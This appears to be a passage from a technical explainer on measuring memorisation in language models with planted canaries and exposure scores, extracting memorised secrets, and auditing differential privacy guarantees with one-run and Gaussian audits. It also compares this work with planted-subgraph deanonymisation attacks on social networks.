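### Estimating the rank

To find the exact rank, the auditor has to score every value in *R*. This is possible for a billion numbers and a small model, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that scoring all 10<sup>16</sup> possible credit card numbers would take one ordinary graphics processor 4,100 years. They give two ways to approximate the rank.

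The simpler one is to score a random sample of control values. Exposure can also be written as

$$\text{exposure} = -\log_2 \Pr_{t \in R}\left[\text{loss}(t) \le \text{loss}(\text{canary})\right]$$

where *t* is a value drawn at random from *R*. If 4 of 1,000 controls have a loss at least as low as the canary's, the estimated probability is 0.004 and the exposure is about 8 bits. But if none of them does, the auditor learns only that the exposure is probably around 10 or higher. A canary with rank 1,000 and one with rank 1 would almost certainly look the same.

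The other approximation is for these highly exposed canaries. The auditor fits a smooth curve to the losses of the sampled controls and uses it to estimate the share of all values that have a lower loss than the canary. Carlini and colleagues used a skew-normal curve, a bell curve that can lean to one side. It closely matched the losses of all billion numbers, and a statistical test on a million of them found no significant difference from the curve.

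The curve continues below the lowest loss in the sample, so the estimate has no upper limit. An auditor can get an exposure of 35 for a nine-digit number even though the true maximum is 29.9. Such a value means that the canary's loss is far below those of the alternatives, so the estimate distinguishes a canary that ranks first by a wide margin from one that barely ranks first.

The shortcut works because all the alternatives have the same form. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) tested it on ordinary text, using 1,000 generated continuations for each of five e-mail openings from the Enron collection. The curve fitted poorly in every case, and the distribution of losses differed from one e-mail to the next. There are also too many possible continuations to list, so exposure suits phone numbers and random codes much better than free prose.

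### Memorisation in small models

The Penn Treebank model had about 600,000 parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Carlini and colleagues stored each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, which reduced the model to about 0.6 megabytes. The training text takes up 1.7 megabytes even when compressed, so the model could not have been storing a complete copy of it. The canary still ranked first, which showed that the model had retained a random number that was of no use for predicting financial news.

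Carlini and colleagues found that a model can memorise a canary without *overtraining*, which means continuing to train after the model has stopped improving on new text. They trained a model on a twentieth of the data and measured exposure as they went. Exposure rose until the model performed best on new text, after ten passes through the data, and then fell slightly. In another run, on a tenth of the data, exposure had already reached 3 bits after one pass and 8 bits after three. It jumped whenever the model trained on a batch containing the canary and tended to drift down in between.

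Standard techniques against overtraining did not prevent memorisation either. Penalising large parameters and randomly switching off parts of the network during training had no effect on exposure. Training with differential privacy did reduce exposure. The choice of architecture made more difference than the standard techniques. Among models of about the same size, recurrent networks, which read text one symbol at a time, had exposures of 35 to 38, while convolutional networks had exposures of 18 to 24 but also predicted text less well.

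The effect also appeared in a translation model. Carlini and colleagues added a sentence containing a random social security number, together with its translation, to a training set of 100,000 English–Vietnamese sentence pairs. Inserting this pair four times was enough for the model to memorise the number completely.

### Smart Compose

The largest test in the paper was on Smart Compose, which was trained on millions of users' e-mails and suggested text to other users. Its vocabulary contained tens of thousands of words. The canaries were phrases of five or seven random words. The researchers treated the first two and last two words as known and the one or three words in the middle as the secret. They inserted each canary a set number of times, ranging from 1 to 10,000, and trained the full model on a billion sequences of words.

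Canaries that appeared only once showed no sign of memorisation, and even 10,000 insertions gave an exposure of only 10. Carlini and colleagues describe this as making the canary 1,000 times more likely than another random phrase. Strictly, exposure depends on rank, so a score of 10 means that only about one possible phrase in 1,000 had a loss as low as the canary's. With a vocabulary of 30,000, for example, three blanks allow 27 trillion phrases, and the canary would rank about 26-billionth, too low for the researchers' extraction methods to find it.

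*Gmail Smart Compose* (2019) reports that the product's engineers used these findings to check that the model memorised only common phrases used by several people.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the low exposure to the vast amount of training data, and a much larger experiment supports this explanation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, after inserting book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. For the same number of insertions, the models trained on more text memorised less on nearly every measure. The larger models memorised more. A canary result therefore applies to a particular model, amount of training data and number of insertions.

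### Recovering the number

High exposure would matter little if nobody could use the model to find the secret. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for a way to recover a canary without scoring every possible value.

Taking the most likely digit at each step does not always produce the most likely complete number. In the Penn Treebank model, the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary began with 2 and had the lowest loss of all complete numbers. Suppose, for example, that a secret has two digits, each either 0 or 1. The first digit is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. After 0, both digits are equally likely, so 00 and 01 each have a probability of 0.30. After 1, the next digit is 0 with probability 0.9, so 10 has a probability of 0.36 and is the most likely number, even though it begins with the less likely digit.

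Carlini and colleagues used a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. It keeps a list of partial numbers and always extends the most probable one. Here it first extends 0, which gives 00 and 01 at 0.30 each. The partial number 1, at 0.4, is now the most probable entry, so the algorithm extends it and finds 10 at 0.36. It can stop there, because adding digits never raises a probability and every other entry on the list is already lower. (The version used in the experiments extended many entries at once to save time and searched a little longer to make up for it.)

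The graph attacker also extends partial matches, but checks each new node against a record of the pattern. Someone extracting a secret has no such record and must rely on the model's probabilities.

For a nine-digit canary that the model had fully memorised, the search needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. The researchers trained many models to the same accuracy, varying the number of insertions and the training method, and tried to extract the canary from each. They always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. The true maximum exposure was about 30 bits, so extraction became possible roughly when the canary ranked first among the possible sequences.

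### Secrets already in the data

Canaries are artificial, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets in the Enron e-mails, which a US regulator had published during its investigation of the company. Some employees had sent credit card or social security numbers. For each of these employees, they trained a separate model on that person's e-mails, and they measured the exposure of ten of the numbers.

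Three of the ten secrets were extracted within hours: a social security number with an exposure of 32 and two card numbers with exposures of 48 and 52. The lowest exposure among the ten was 10, far above what chance would normally produce. These secrets had entered the training data through ordinary use, so models can memorise real secrets as well as artificial canaries.

One card number had an exposure of 36 but resisted extraction, although the social security number at 32 did not. The reason is that a 16-digit number can carry up to 53 bits. At an exposure of 36, more than 100,000 candidates could still rank ahead of the right one. (The card number extracted at 48 bits also falls short of 53, but card issuers do not use every combination of digits, so the real maximum is lower.)

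The researchers had some advantages over an outsider. They knew the format of each secret and the text around it, and they could read the model's probabilities directly, while many deployed systems return only the generated text. In a test on models that had partly memorised a canary, accounting for the characters on both sides of it raised the average exposure from 6.1 to 7.5 bits.

### Hiding the secret from the input

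The early models learned to predict every part of a running text. Developers now often fine-tune a model on pairs of inputs and replies, such as a customer's question and a good answer. This *supervised fine-tuning* commonly lowers the loss only on the reply, so the model can use the input but is not trained to predict it.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) show in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, that this distinction can determine whether a model memorises a canary at all. They tested text models from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and four models that take both images and text.

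In the researchers' simplest task, the model rewrites a clumsy e-mail in formal language. Each canary is an e-mail from an invented sender with a four-digit code, and the rewritten version always includes the code. The researchers varied only the input, which showed the code in some runs and "[redacted]" in others. After training, they hid the code in every input and ranked the correct code among all 10,000 possibilities. The maximum exposure was therefore log<sub>2</sub> 10,000, or 13.29.

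They repeated the comparison on tasks that the models had to learn, including classifying bank customers' questions and answering questions about financial tables. For the image models, the code was a longer string in a screenshot, and they ranked it against 19,999 others, so the maximum exposure was 14.29. The table gives median exposures for three of the models.

| Model and task | Code visible in training input | Code redacted from training input |
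|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank questions | 1.18 after 64 appearances | 13.29 (maximum) after 16 |
| Qwen3-14B, financial tables | 0.87 after 512 appearances | 13.29 (maximum) after 32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 (maximum) after 4 |

When the code was visible in the input, exposure stayed close to chance, even though training had rewarded the model hundreds of times for producing the code. A further test suggests why. When the researchers put a different code in the input, GPT-OSS-20B produced the new code every time, so it had learned to copy. Copying is enough to predict the reply, so training does little to make the model link the code to the sender's name or the rest of the message. When the code is redacted, the model can predict it only by making that link.

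Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried inputs that contained a disguised version of the code. One scheme keeps the first digit and replaces each later digit with the last digit of the sum of that digit and the original digit before it. It then writes each result as a fruit, from apple for 0 to mango for 9, so 2893 becomes "cherry apple kiwi cherry". The input still fully determines the code, but the model cannot simply copy the code from it. Exposure was generally between the values for visible and redacted codes.

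However, the models had largely memorised which fruits went with which code and had not fully learned the rule. After each canary had appeared 64 times, two Qwen3 models each recovered all 64 training codes from their fruits, but one recovered only four of 256 new codes and the other only five. They usually got the first digit of a new code right, but that digit requires no addition.

Sensitive information in an input may still be recoverable, despite the result for visible codes. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied names that appeared in the inputs but not in the replies. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from German hospital records, then gave them the text leading up to a patient's name, plus the name's first letter. Llama 3.2 1B completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning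 and 91 after, although there were only 15 different names among them each time. Llama 3.1 8B completed 83 before and 48 after. The evidence that fine-tuning generally increases recovery of names is therefore mixed, but some names remained recoverable. How often a name occurred in the records explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it.

### Timing and other canaries

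Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries that appear equally often can have very different exposures. In Qwen3-1.7B, moving eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. Similarly, Wei and colleagues had found that their models did not retain text inserted only in the first quarter of training.

But later appearances don't always leave a stronger trace. Many developers reduce the *learning rate*, the size of each training step, towards the end of a run. When the OpenAI researchers did this with GPT-OSS-20B, eight early appearances gave a median of 8.76 and eight late ones gave 1.32. With a constant learning rate, the medians were 3.68 for early appearances and 13.29 for late ones. Smaller steps near the end leave less of a trace, which would explain the reversal, though the runs differed in more than the shape of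 the schedule.

A canary's exposure can also depend on the other canaries in the data, an effect called *interference*. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a fixed group of 64 canaries at fixed points in training and added a second group of 64. Exposure was higher for 86% of the measurements, by a median of 4.77 bits, when the second group came shortly before the end of the first rather than shortly after it. The data contained the same canaries the same number of times in both cases.

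Wei and colleagues, however, found little interference when they compared models trained on all their inserted texts with models trained on only one category, such as biographies. They compared average results for very different kinds of text, while the OpenAI canaries all had the same format and purpose. Interference may therefore matter most among similar canaries, the kind auditors usually insert.

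### One value and its alternatives

Exposure measures how much a model helps someone pick out one inserted value from a chosen set of alternatives. The same model can give a different exposure when the set changes. The codes in the screenshot experiments came from a space of about 8.8 trillion possibilities, but the researchers scored only 20,000 of them. A code that ranks first in that sample gets the maximum exposure of 14.29, but hundreds of millions of unscored codes could still rank above it.

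A model that ranks the correct value first may still not produce it. After 16 appearances with the code redacted, Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked the correct code first in 199 of 216 tests but generated it in only 73. Exposure detects memorisation before ordinary use reveals it, so an auditor should report both exposure and generation results.

Jagielski connects exposure to the hit and false-alarm rates of membership inference. Suppose the median canary has an exposure of 6, and the auditor guesses that any value with a lower loss than that canary's was in the training data. The auditor then flags about half the inserted canaries, but only about one in 64 controls. The auditor can turn these two rates into a lower bound on ε.

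All these figures are for canaries, and Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that their results do not directly indicate how easily anyone could extract a real private record. An exposure of 29.9 for 281265017 shows that the model ranks that number first among a billion. It does not measure how well the model has memorised a customer's address in the same training data, because the address has a different set of alternatives and different surrounding text.

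## What do many canaries prove about a privacy guarantee?

Exposure measures how well one model has memorised one canary. A developer who trains with differential privacy makes a broader claim about how much any single record can affect the result of training. A mathematical proof of this claim gives an upper bound on the privacy parameter ε. The true ε may be lower, because proofs are often cautious, or higher, if the code does not do what the proof assumes. An auditor attacks the training procedure and uses the results to derive a lower bound on ε. If this lower bound is above the proved upper bound, the proof or the code almost certainly contains an error.

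### From guesses to a bound on epsilon

Suppose an auditor flips a fair coin to decide whether to put a canary in the training data, and someone who sees only the trained model guesses how the coin fell. The coin puts the guesser at even odds, so the limit given earlier for such an observer applies. Under *pure* differential privacy, where δ is zero, Bayes' rule allows the guess to be right with probability at most

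$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

For the coin-flip survey's ε of about 1.1, the limit is 75%. It applies to every way of guessing, including methods nobody has thought of yet, because a guesser who works only from the model can't get more information from it than it contains.

An audit uses this limit in reverse. If the guesses are right more often than a given ε allows, either the true ε is higher or the guesser was lucky. The auditor therefore treats the claimed ε as a hypothesis and calculates how often a procedure that satisfies it would give a score at least as good. For the survey's ε and 100 guesses, the expected number of right guesses is at most 75. At that limit, the guesser would get 82 or more right about 6% of the time and 83 or more about 4% of the time, so an auditor working at 95% confidence needs at least 83 right guesses to reject the claimed ε.

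The auditor turns this test into a lower bound by finding the largest ε that the score rules out. The 95% means that if many auditors used this method, at most 5% of them would report a bound above the true ε.

### Many runs or many canaries

The most direct way to collect guesses is to train the model many times, with and without one canary. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea did this in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) to audit DP-SGD, the standard method for training neural networks with differential privacy. At each training step, each example has a *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the change it would make to the model's parameters. DP-SGD shortens any gradient above a fixed length and adds random noise to the total, so that no example can have much effect. Their canaries were "poisoning" examples, designed to leave as strong a trace as possible.

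Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) note in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that the bound from this kind of audit approaches the true ε for any procedure, given the best choice of data and attack and enough runs. That takes hundreds or thousands of runs, which few developers could afford for a large model.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many runs with many canaries. Their one-run audit has five steps:

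1. Create the canaries and flip a fair coin for each one. Heads puts it in the training data, and tails keeps it out as a control.
2. Train the model once, on the chosen canaries and the ordinary data.
3. Score every canary, for example by how much its loss fell during training.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, and make no guess about those in between.
5. Count the right guesses and convert the count into a lower bound on ε.

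The auditor has to plant canaries before training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using *natural identifiers*, random strings that were already in the data, which may avoid this requirement.

All the guesses in a one-run audit come from the same model, so they are not independent. Steinke and colleagues point out that earlier researchers who attacked many examples in a single run had to assume independence to get a bound. Treating the whole set of canaries as one large change to the data would avoid this assumption, but the permitted factor would then grow from e<sup>ε</sup> to e<sup>mε</sup> for *m* canaries, which is far too loose to be useful.

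Steinke and colleagues solved the problem by imagining that someone reveals the coins one at a time after training. Whatever the earlier coins showed, the next one decides the presence of a single record, so differential privacy still limits the probability of guessing it right to e<sup>ε</sup>/(e<sup>ε</sup> + 1). The number of right guesses therefore can't be systematically higher than if the guesses were independent and each had this probability of being right, so the auditor can use the ordinary formula for repeated coin tosses, with a correction if δ is above zero.

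### How much a perfect score is worth

The arithmetic is simplest when every guess is right. If each of 100 guesses is right with probability *p*, all of them are right with probability *p*<sup>100</sup>. That probability is 5% when *p* is 0.9705, which corresponds to an ε of ln(0.9705/0.0295), or about 3.5. The table gives bounds for other scores, all for pure differential privacy at 95% confidence.

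| Right guesses | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 0.2 |
| 90 out of 100 | 1.6 |
| 100 out of 100 | 3.5 |
| 900 out of 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 out of 1,000 | 5.8 |

A success rate of exactly 90% corresponds to an ε of 2.2. The bound from 900 out of 1,000 is closer to 2.2 than the bound from 90 out of 100, because luck has less effect on a larger sample.

The number of guesses also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. If all *r* guesses are correct, the bound is about ln(*r*/3), so raising it by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many guesses. Establishing a bound of 8 would take about 8,900 guesses, all correct. With 100 canaries, the bound cannot exceed 3.5, even if the auditor guesses all of them correctly. The same limit applies to an audit with one canary and 100 training runs.

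The graph attacker needs only one match, because a planted subgraph of 48 accounts contains the results of 1,081 coin flips, and a group of strangers would have to match all of them to be mistaken for it. A guess about whether a single canary was included has an even chance of being right by luck, so it proves little on its own. The attacker also wants to find the planted accounts in one particular graph, whereas an auditor wants to learn about a training procedure, and ε compares the probabilities of all the models that procedure could have produced. The auditor needs many trials to estimate those probabilities.

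### Image classifiers and language models

Steinke and colleagues tried their audit on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. They used 5,000 canaries and a powerful auditor, who could see the model at every training step (a *white-box* audit) and insert gradients of any form instead of pictures. When the proof guaranteed an ε of at most 1, 2, 4 or 8, the audit gave a lower bound of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 or 3.5 respectively. At ε = 8, the canaries lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

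The researchers tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, so their actual confidence was somewhat below the stated 95%. The audit was also much weaker when they could insert only pictures and see only the finished model, especially when the training data included many ordinary examples alongside the canaries.

Steinke and colleagues show, with a calculation that involves no training, that part of the gap between 1.8 and 4 comes from the method. Each of 100,000 canaries gets a score of +1 if it is included and −1 if it is not, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. The proved ε is 4.38, for a δ of 0.00001. Most scores are ambiguous, so the auditor should guess only about the most extreme ones. The best result comes from about 1,500 guesses, of which about 95% are right, and the bound is still only 2.675. More guesses would include more ambiguous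 scores, and a high success rate on fewer guesses could more easily be due to chance. The correction for δ lowers the bound further.

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure on language models, under conditions closer to ordinary use. They ran a *black-box* audit, in which the auditor can insert only text and sees only the probabilities that the finished model assigns. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on conversations or restaurant descriptions, and the training had a proved ε of 4. They created 1,000 canaries, inserted about half and made 100 guesses.

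Each canary was a run of random tokens followed by a one-token secret. When the secret was an ordinary token chosen at random, the audit found almost nothing. Its bound averaged 0.09 at 95% confidence over four combinations of dataset and fine-tuning method. When the researchers instead added new tokens to the model's vocabulary and used them only as secrets, the average bound rose to 0.97, and it reached about 1.3 for larger versions of GPT-2. A model stores a separate list of numbers for each token, and Panda and colleagues reason that a token found nowhere else in the data leaves an unusually clear trace in its list.

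Even if all 100 guesses had been correct, they could not have confirmed the full ε of 4. At the stricter 99% confidence level that the researchers also used, the highest possible bound was 2.99.

The result also depended on how they trained the models. Each canary appeared about 100 times in the main experiments, and the bound was zero when each appeared only about once. It was also zero when they trained the models to predict the whole canary rather than only the secret, because the loss on the random tokens in front made the scores noisier. A canary made to be easy to detect is a fair test of differential privacy, which is meant to protect every possible record, even though a developer's own test text would not normally contain invented tokens.

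New tokens were not always the best choice. Without differential privacy, they raised the true positive rate for the smallest Qwen2.5 model from 4.2% to 49.6%, at a false positive rate of 1%. But for Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary random tokens gave 44.2% and new tokens gave only 28.2%.

### Using the scores instead of the guesses

Counting correct guesses discards information because a score far above the threshold counts the same as one just above it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves. It gives each canary its own direction in the model's parameter space and measures how far the noisy update moves in that direction at every step. The score is based on the sum of these measurements over the whole run.

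A sum of many small random amounts tends to follow a bell curve. The scores of the included canaries therefore form one bell curve, and those of the excluded canaries form another, centred on a lower value. The auditor estimates the centre and width of each curve and calculates ε from these estimates. To allow for chance, the auditor reports the smallest ε compatible with the scores at 95% confidence.

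On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proved ε of 8, the new method gave a bound of about 6.7, compared with about 3.3 for the method of Steinke and colleagues and about 4.7 for an improved guessing method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025). The new method does not count guesses, so the number of guesses does not limit its bound. With 100 canaries it produced higher bounds than the other two did with nearly 2,500.

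Agrawal and colleagues also put three deliberate errors into the training code while still claiming an ε of 8. An audit detects an error if its lower bound on ε exceeds 8.

| Error | Actual ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for gradients half as long | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
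| Examples used twice as often | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The Gaussian method caught all three errors, the improved guessing method caught two, and the original one-run audit caught none. A loose audit can therefore miss a serious fault, so a low bound is weak evidence of good privacy.

The higher Gaussian bounds are valid only if the scores follow bell curves, whereas the proof by Steinke and colleagues works for any training procedure. Agrawal and colleagues checked the scores of the excluded canaries against the predicted curve and found a close match except at the extremes, where there were few scores to compare. Their method also needs white-box access, so an auditor who can only query a finished language model can't use it.

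### When canaries disturb one another

The proof for one-run audits shows that links between guesses can't make the bound too high, but they can still make it too low. If one canary's presence changes another's score, the guesser has more trouble telling whether the second canary was in the training data.

*Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) explains this with least-squares regression, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Training picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors.

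Suppose the ordinary data has two examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a correct output of 0 for both. Training on these alone sets both weights to 0. Canary A has the input (1, 0), and canary B has either (0, 1) or (0.6, 0.8). The correct output for each canary is 1. The table shows the loss on B, which is half the squared error.

| Canaries in the training data | Loss on B if its input is (0, 1) | Loss on B if its input is (0.6, 0.8) |
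|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A only | 0.500 | 0.245 |
| B only | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.125 | 0.074 |

With the input (0, 1), the loss on B depends only on whether B was included. With (0.6, 0.8), including A halves the loss on B even when B is absent, which makes B look like part of the training data. Including B then lowers the loss by only 0.171, compared with 0.375 when A is absent. A guesser could still tell whether B was included here, but in an audit with hundreds of canaries, many such effects can add up and hide the difference.

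Dagréou and colleagues prove a general formula for the change in the loss on B when A joins the training data:

$$\text{change} = \gamma \, x_A^{\top} K^{-1} x_B$$

Here *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> are the canaries' inputs, *K* is a matrix computed from the inputs of the ordinary data, and γ is a number that depends on both canaries and the weights. In the example, *K*<sup>−1</sup> has no effect, and the rest of the product is the dot product of *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub>. The dot product is 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so those canaries do not interfere, and it is 0.6 for (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

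The last layer of a neural network acts much like a regression model on the features that the earlier layers compute, so Dagréou and colleagues look for canaries whose features overlap as little as possible. Their method, IBIS, starts with training examples that have a strong effect on their own scores and little effect on one another's, then adjusts the examples to improve both properties.

They tested 1,000 such canaries on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without differential privacy. Penalising overlap cut their measure of interference by about a factor of ten and raised the true positive rate from 11% to 31%, at a false positive rate of 5%. The true positive rate was 22% for deliberately mislabelled pictures and 5% for randomly chosen ones, which is no better than chance.

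These gains mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the classifier with differential privacy. With a proved ε of 10, the average lower bound was 0.98 for IBIS canaries, 0.45 for mislabelled pictures and 0.21 for random ones. At a proved ε of 1, every type of canary gave a bound close to zero. The audit was black-box, which helps explain why its bounds are far below the 6.7 out of 8 that Agrawal and colleagues obtained with white-box access.

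Dagréou and colleagues' one-run audit was much faster than their multi-run audit but had a lower true positive rate. For the multi-run audit, they trained the classifier 1,288 times without differential privacy to test one carefully designed canary. This took 167.5 hours on a graphics processor and gave a true positive rate of 72%. The one-run audit took about eight minutes, after 1.2 hours spent designing the canaries, and its rate was 31%. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of training runs and the second is a share of canaries. Dagréou and colleagues leave open whether better canaries could close the gap.

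All their models were image classifiers, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to language models. Text canaries also appear to interfere with each other. In the OpenAI experiments described earlier, the position of a second group of canaries in the training run changed the exposure of the first.

### What one run cannot reveal

Interference is one of three reasons Keinan and colleagues give for the limits of one-run audits. They illustrate each reason with a procedure that has no privacy, in the sense that its ε is infinite, but that a one-run audit would rate as almost perfectly private.

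One procedure publishes a single randomly chosen record. The auditor can be certain about that canary but learns nothing about the others. A high bound requires many correct guesses, and the auditor would be making nearly all of them at random.

Another procedure publishes the entire dataset in about one run out of 100 and nothing in the others. A single run will most likely miss the leak, and any audit with only a few runs has the same problem.

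The third procedure shows interference most clearly. Each record is a 0 or a 1, and the procedure reveals only whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Someone who knows every record except one can work out the missing record with certainty, which is why ε is infinite. But in a one-run audit, coin flips decide all the records and the guesser knows none of them. With three or more records, the answer "odd" leaves each of them equally likely to be 0 or 1.

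Differential privacy protects each record against someone who may know all the others, but the guesser in a one-run audit does not know them. Keinan and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive audit, in which the guesser learns the true answer for each canary after guessing and can use it for the next guess. They prove that its bounds are still valid. In a small simulation of DP-SGD, the adaptive bounds kept rising as the researchers added canaries, while the ordinary one-run bounds began to fall once more than five canaries shared each parameter.

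Using more canaries can be worthwhile even if it causes some interference. In another simulation with 1,000 parameters and a proved ε of 2, the ordinary audit gave a bound of 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight. Beyond a certain number of canaries, the added interference outweighed the benefit.

### Many attackers in one network

Planted subgraphs should not have this trouble, if Backstrom and colleagues are right that simultaneous attacks on one network will very probably all succeed. They say this "without going into the technical details" and give no proof, but their uniqueness theorem makes it easy to see why it should be true.

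The theorem covers any host network, so each attacker can treat the accounts planted by the others as part of that network. Each attacker therefore has the same small chance of failure as before, but in a slightly larger network. The chance that at least one attacker fails is at most the sum of these chances.

Suppose 1,000 attackers each plant 48 accounts in a network of 4.4 million. The chance that a given attacker's pattern has a second copy is at most about one in two million, counting, as before, only copies that share no node with the planted set. The chance that any of the 1,000 patterns has such a copy is at most about one in 2,000.

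Two attackers can even choose the same target, because each recognises it by its links to their own planted accounts, which another attacker's links do not change. A link between two attackers' accounts is like a link from a stranger, which a large enough pattern can survive. This argument does not cover attackers who plant only seven accounts, as in the LiveJournal experiment.

Planted subgraphs stay separate because the data holder copies each link into the released graph individually, so one attacker's links are there whether or not anyone else has planted any. In training, however, every included canary changes the same model parameters, and the auditor calculates every score from the combined result. One canary can therefore affect another's score even if the two have no text in common.

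*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) gives a condition for one-run audits: the procedure must draw on at least as many independent sources of randomness as there are canaries. If a procedure adds separate noise to each of 1,000 numbers, an auditor can assign one number to each of 1,000 canaries and read each one without interference from the others. Steinke and colleagues did something similar on CIFAR-10, where each inserted gradient changed one parameter that no other canary's gradient changed. These canaries come closest to separate subgraphs, but they require control over the training process, because someone who can only add text to the training data cannot choose which parameters it will change.

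## How much randomness does a signature need, and does more always help?

A signature is useful only if nothing else is likely to match it by chance. The planter makes such a match unlikely by choosing the signature at random, and this randomness is measured in bits. A fair coin flip provides one bit, and a choice among *N* equally likely values provides log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. In an exact copy of a graph, extra bits make an accidental match less likely and do no harm. But a model has to learn a canary during training, and it may learn a slightly odd e-mail more easily than sixty random tokens.

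### The bits in seven accounts

The seven accounts in the LiveJournal experiment form 21 pairs. The path links six of these pairs, and coin flips decide whether to link each of the other 15, so the internal links have 15 bits of randomness, or 32,768 equally likely outcomes. Singling out one node among 4.4 million takes about 22 bits. Even if only one seven-node path started at each node, about 134 of those paths would match the attacker's coin flips by chance.

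Far more paths than that start at each node, because the average user had 35 links and a path can continue along any of them. A rough count gives 4.4 million × 35<sup>6</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> paths, of which about 250 billion would match. With so many paths, it is unsurprising that Backstrom and colleagues found all 734 possible patterns already in LiveJournal.

The accounts' degrees supply the missing bits. In one series of trials, the attacker drew each outside degree from the 41 values between 20 and 60. Each draw adds 5.4 bits, so seven add about 37. In the other series, the attacker drew from the 11 values between 10 and 20, so seven draws add about 24 bits.

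These figures are only nominal, because they count the attacker's options and not the other members who happen to have the same degree. Suppose every member of a network had exactly 30 links. A planted account with 30 links would have the same degree as everyone else, while one with 31 would be unique, even if the attacker had drawn both numbers from the same range.

In the LiveJournal results, with outside degrees from 10 to 20, about 70,000 of the 4.4 million nodes had the same degree as the first account. That is one in 63, so testing for that degree gave about 6 bits of information, compared with a nominal 3.5.

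The size of the search tree gives an estimate for the second test. The first two accounts are always linked, so only the degree test can exclude a candidate for second place. The 70,000 starting nodes had roughly 1.3 million neighbours, and the tree had only about 20,000 entries beyond its first level. At most one neighbour in 65 can have passed, which again makes the test worth about 6 bits.

At most two in seven false starts therefore led to a second node. If every later degree test thins out the candidates equally well, and each coin flip halves the number that remain, the expected number of complete false matches is

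$$70{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{7}\right)^{6} \times 2^{-15} \approx 0.001$$

The same calculation gives about 0.13 false matches for six accounts and about 7 for five accounts. It is crude, but it fits the finding that seven accounts were enough for a high success rate.

Rare degrees help identify a group more than common ones do. In the passive attack, Backstrom and colleagues found that groups of only three or four friends could often locate themselves in the anonymised network. They attributed this to the friends' degrees, which were often well above 60 and shared by few other users. When they looked only at groups with degrees like those of the planted accounts, the advantage disappeared.

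How much information a degree provides depends on the network, which the attacker has not yet seen in full, whereas a coin flip provides one bit in any network. An eighth account adds six coin flips.

This extra randomness does not make the pattern less likely to survive, because naive anonymisation copies every link. But a larger pattern requires the attacker to open more accounts and keep them from being noticed.

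### The bits in a canary

The same unit applies to canaries. The table compares the random choices in several signatures that researchers have planted or proposed.

| Signature | Random choices | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Internal links of seven accounts | 15 coin flips | 15 |
| Outside degrees of seven accounts, 10 to 20 | 7 choices among 11 values | 24 (nominal) |
| Outside degrees of seven accounts, 20 to 60 | 7 choices among 41 values | 37 (nominal) |
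| Links of 12 accounts in the cut-based attack | 66 coin flips | 66 |
| Internal links of 48 accounts | 1,081 coin flips | 1,081 |
| Four-digit code | 4 digits | 13 |
| Nine-digit number | 9 digits | 30 |
| Code in a screenshot | 1 of 8 prefixes, then 8 characters from a set of 32 | 43 |
| Sixty random tokens | 60 choices among about 260,000 tokens | 1,079 |

Sixty random tokens from the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 happen to contain almost exactly as many bits as a subgraph of 48 accounts. An auditor needs far fewer bits, because the auditor already has the canary and only has to test the model on it, whereas the graph attacker has to find the subgraph among everything else in the network.

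The auditor does have to make sure no two canaries are the same, since a control that matched an inserted canary would spoil the comparison. A set of 6,000 canaries contains about 18 million pairs. If each canary had only two random tokens, or 36 bits, the chance of any match among those pairs would be below 0.03%. Beyond about 40 bits, a match is already so unlikely that more randomness hardly helps, and the auditor's main concern is whether the model will learn the canary.

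The number of bits doesn't determine that. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on disguised versions of the 43-bit codes in their screenshot experiments, with each code appearing four times.

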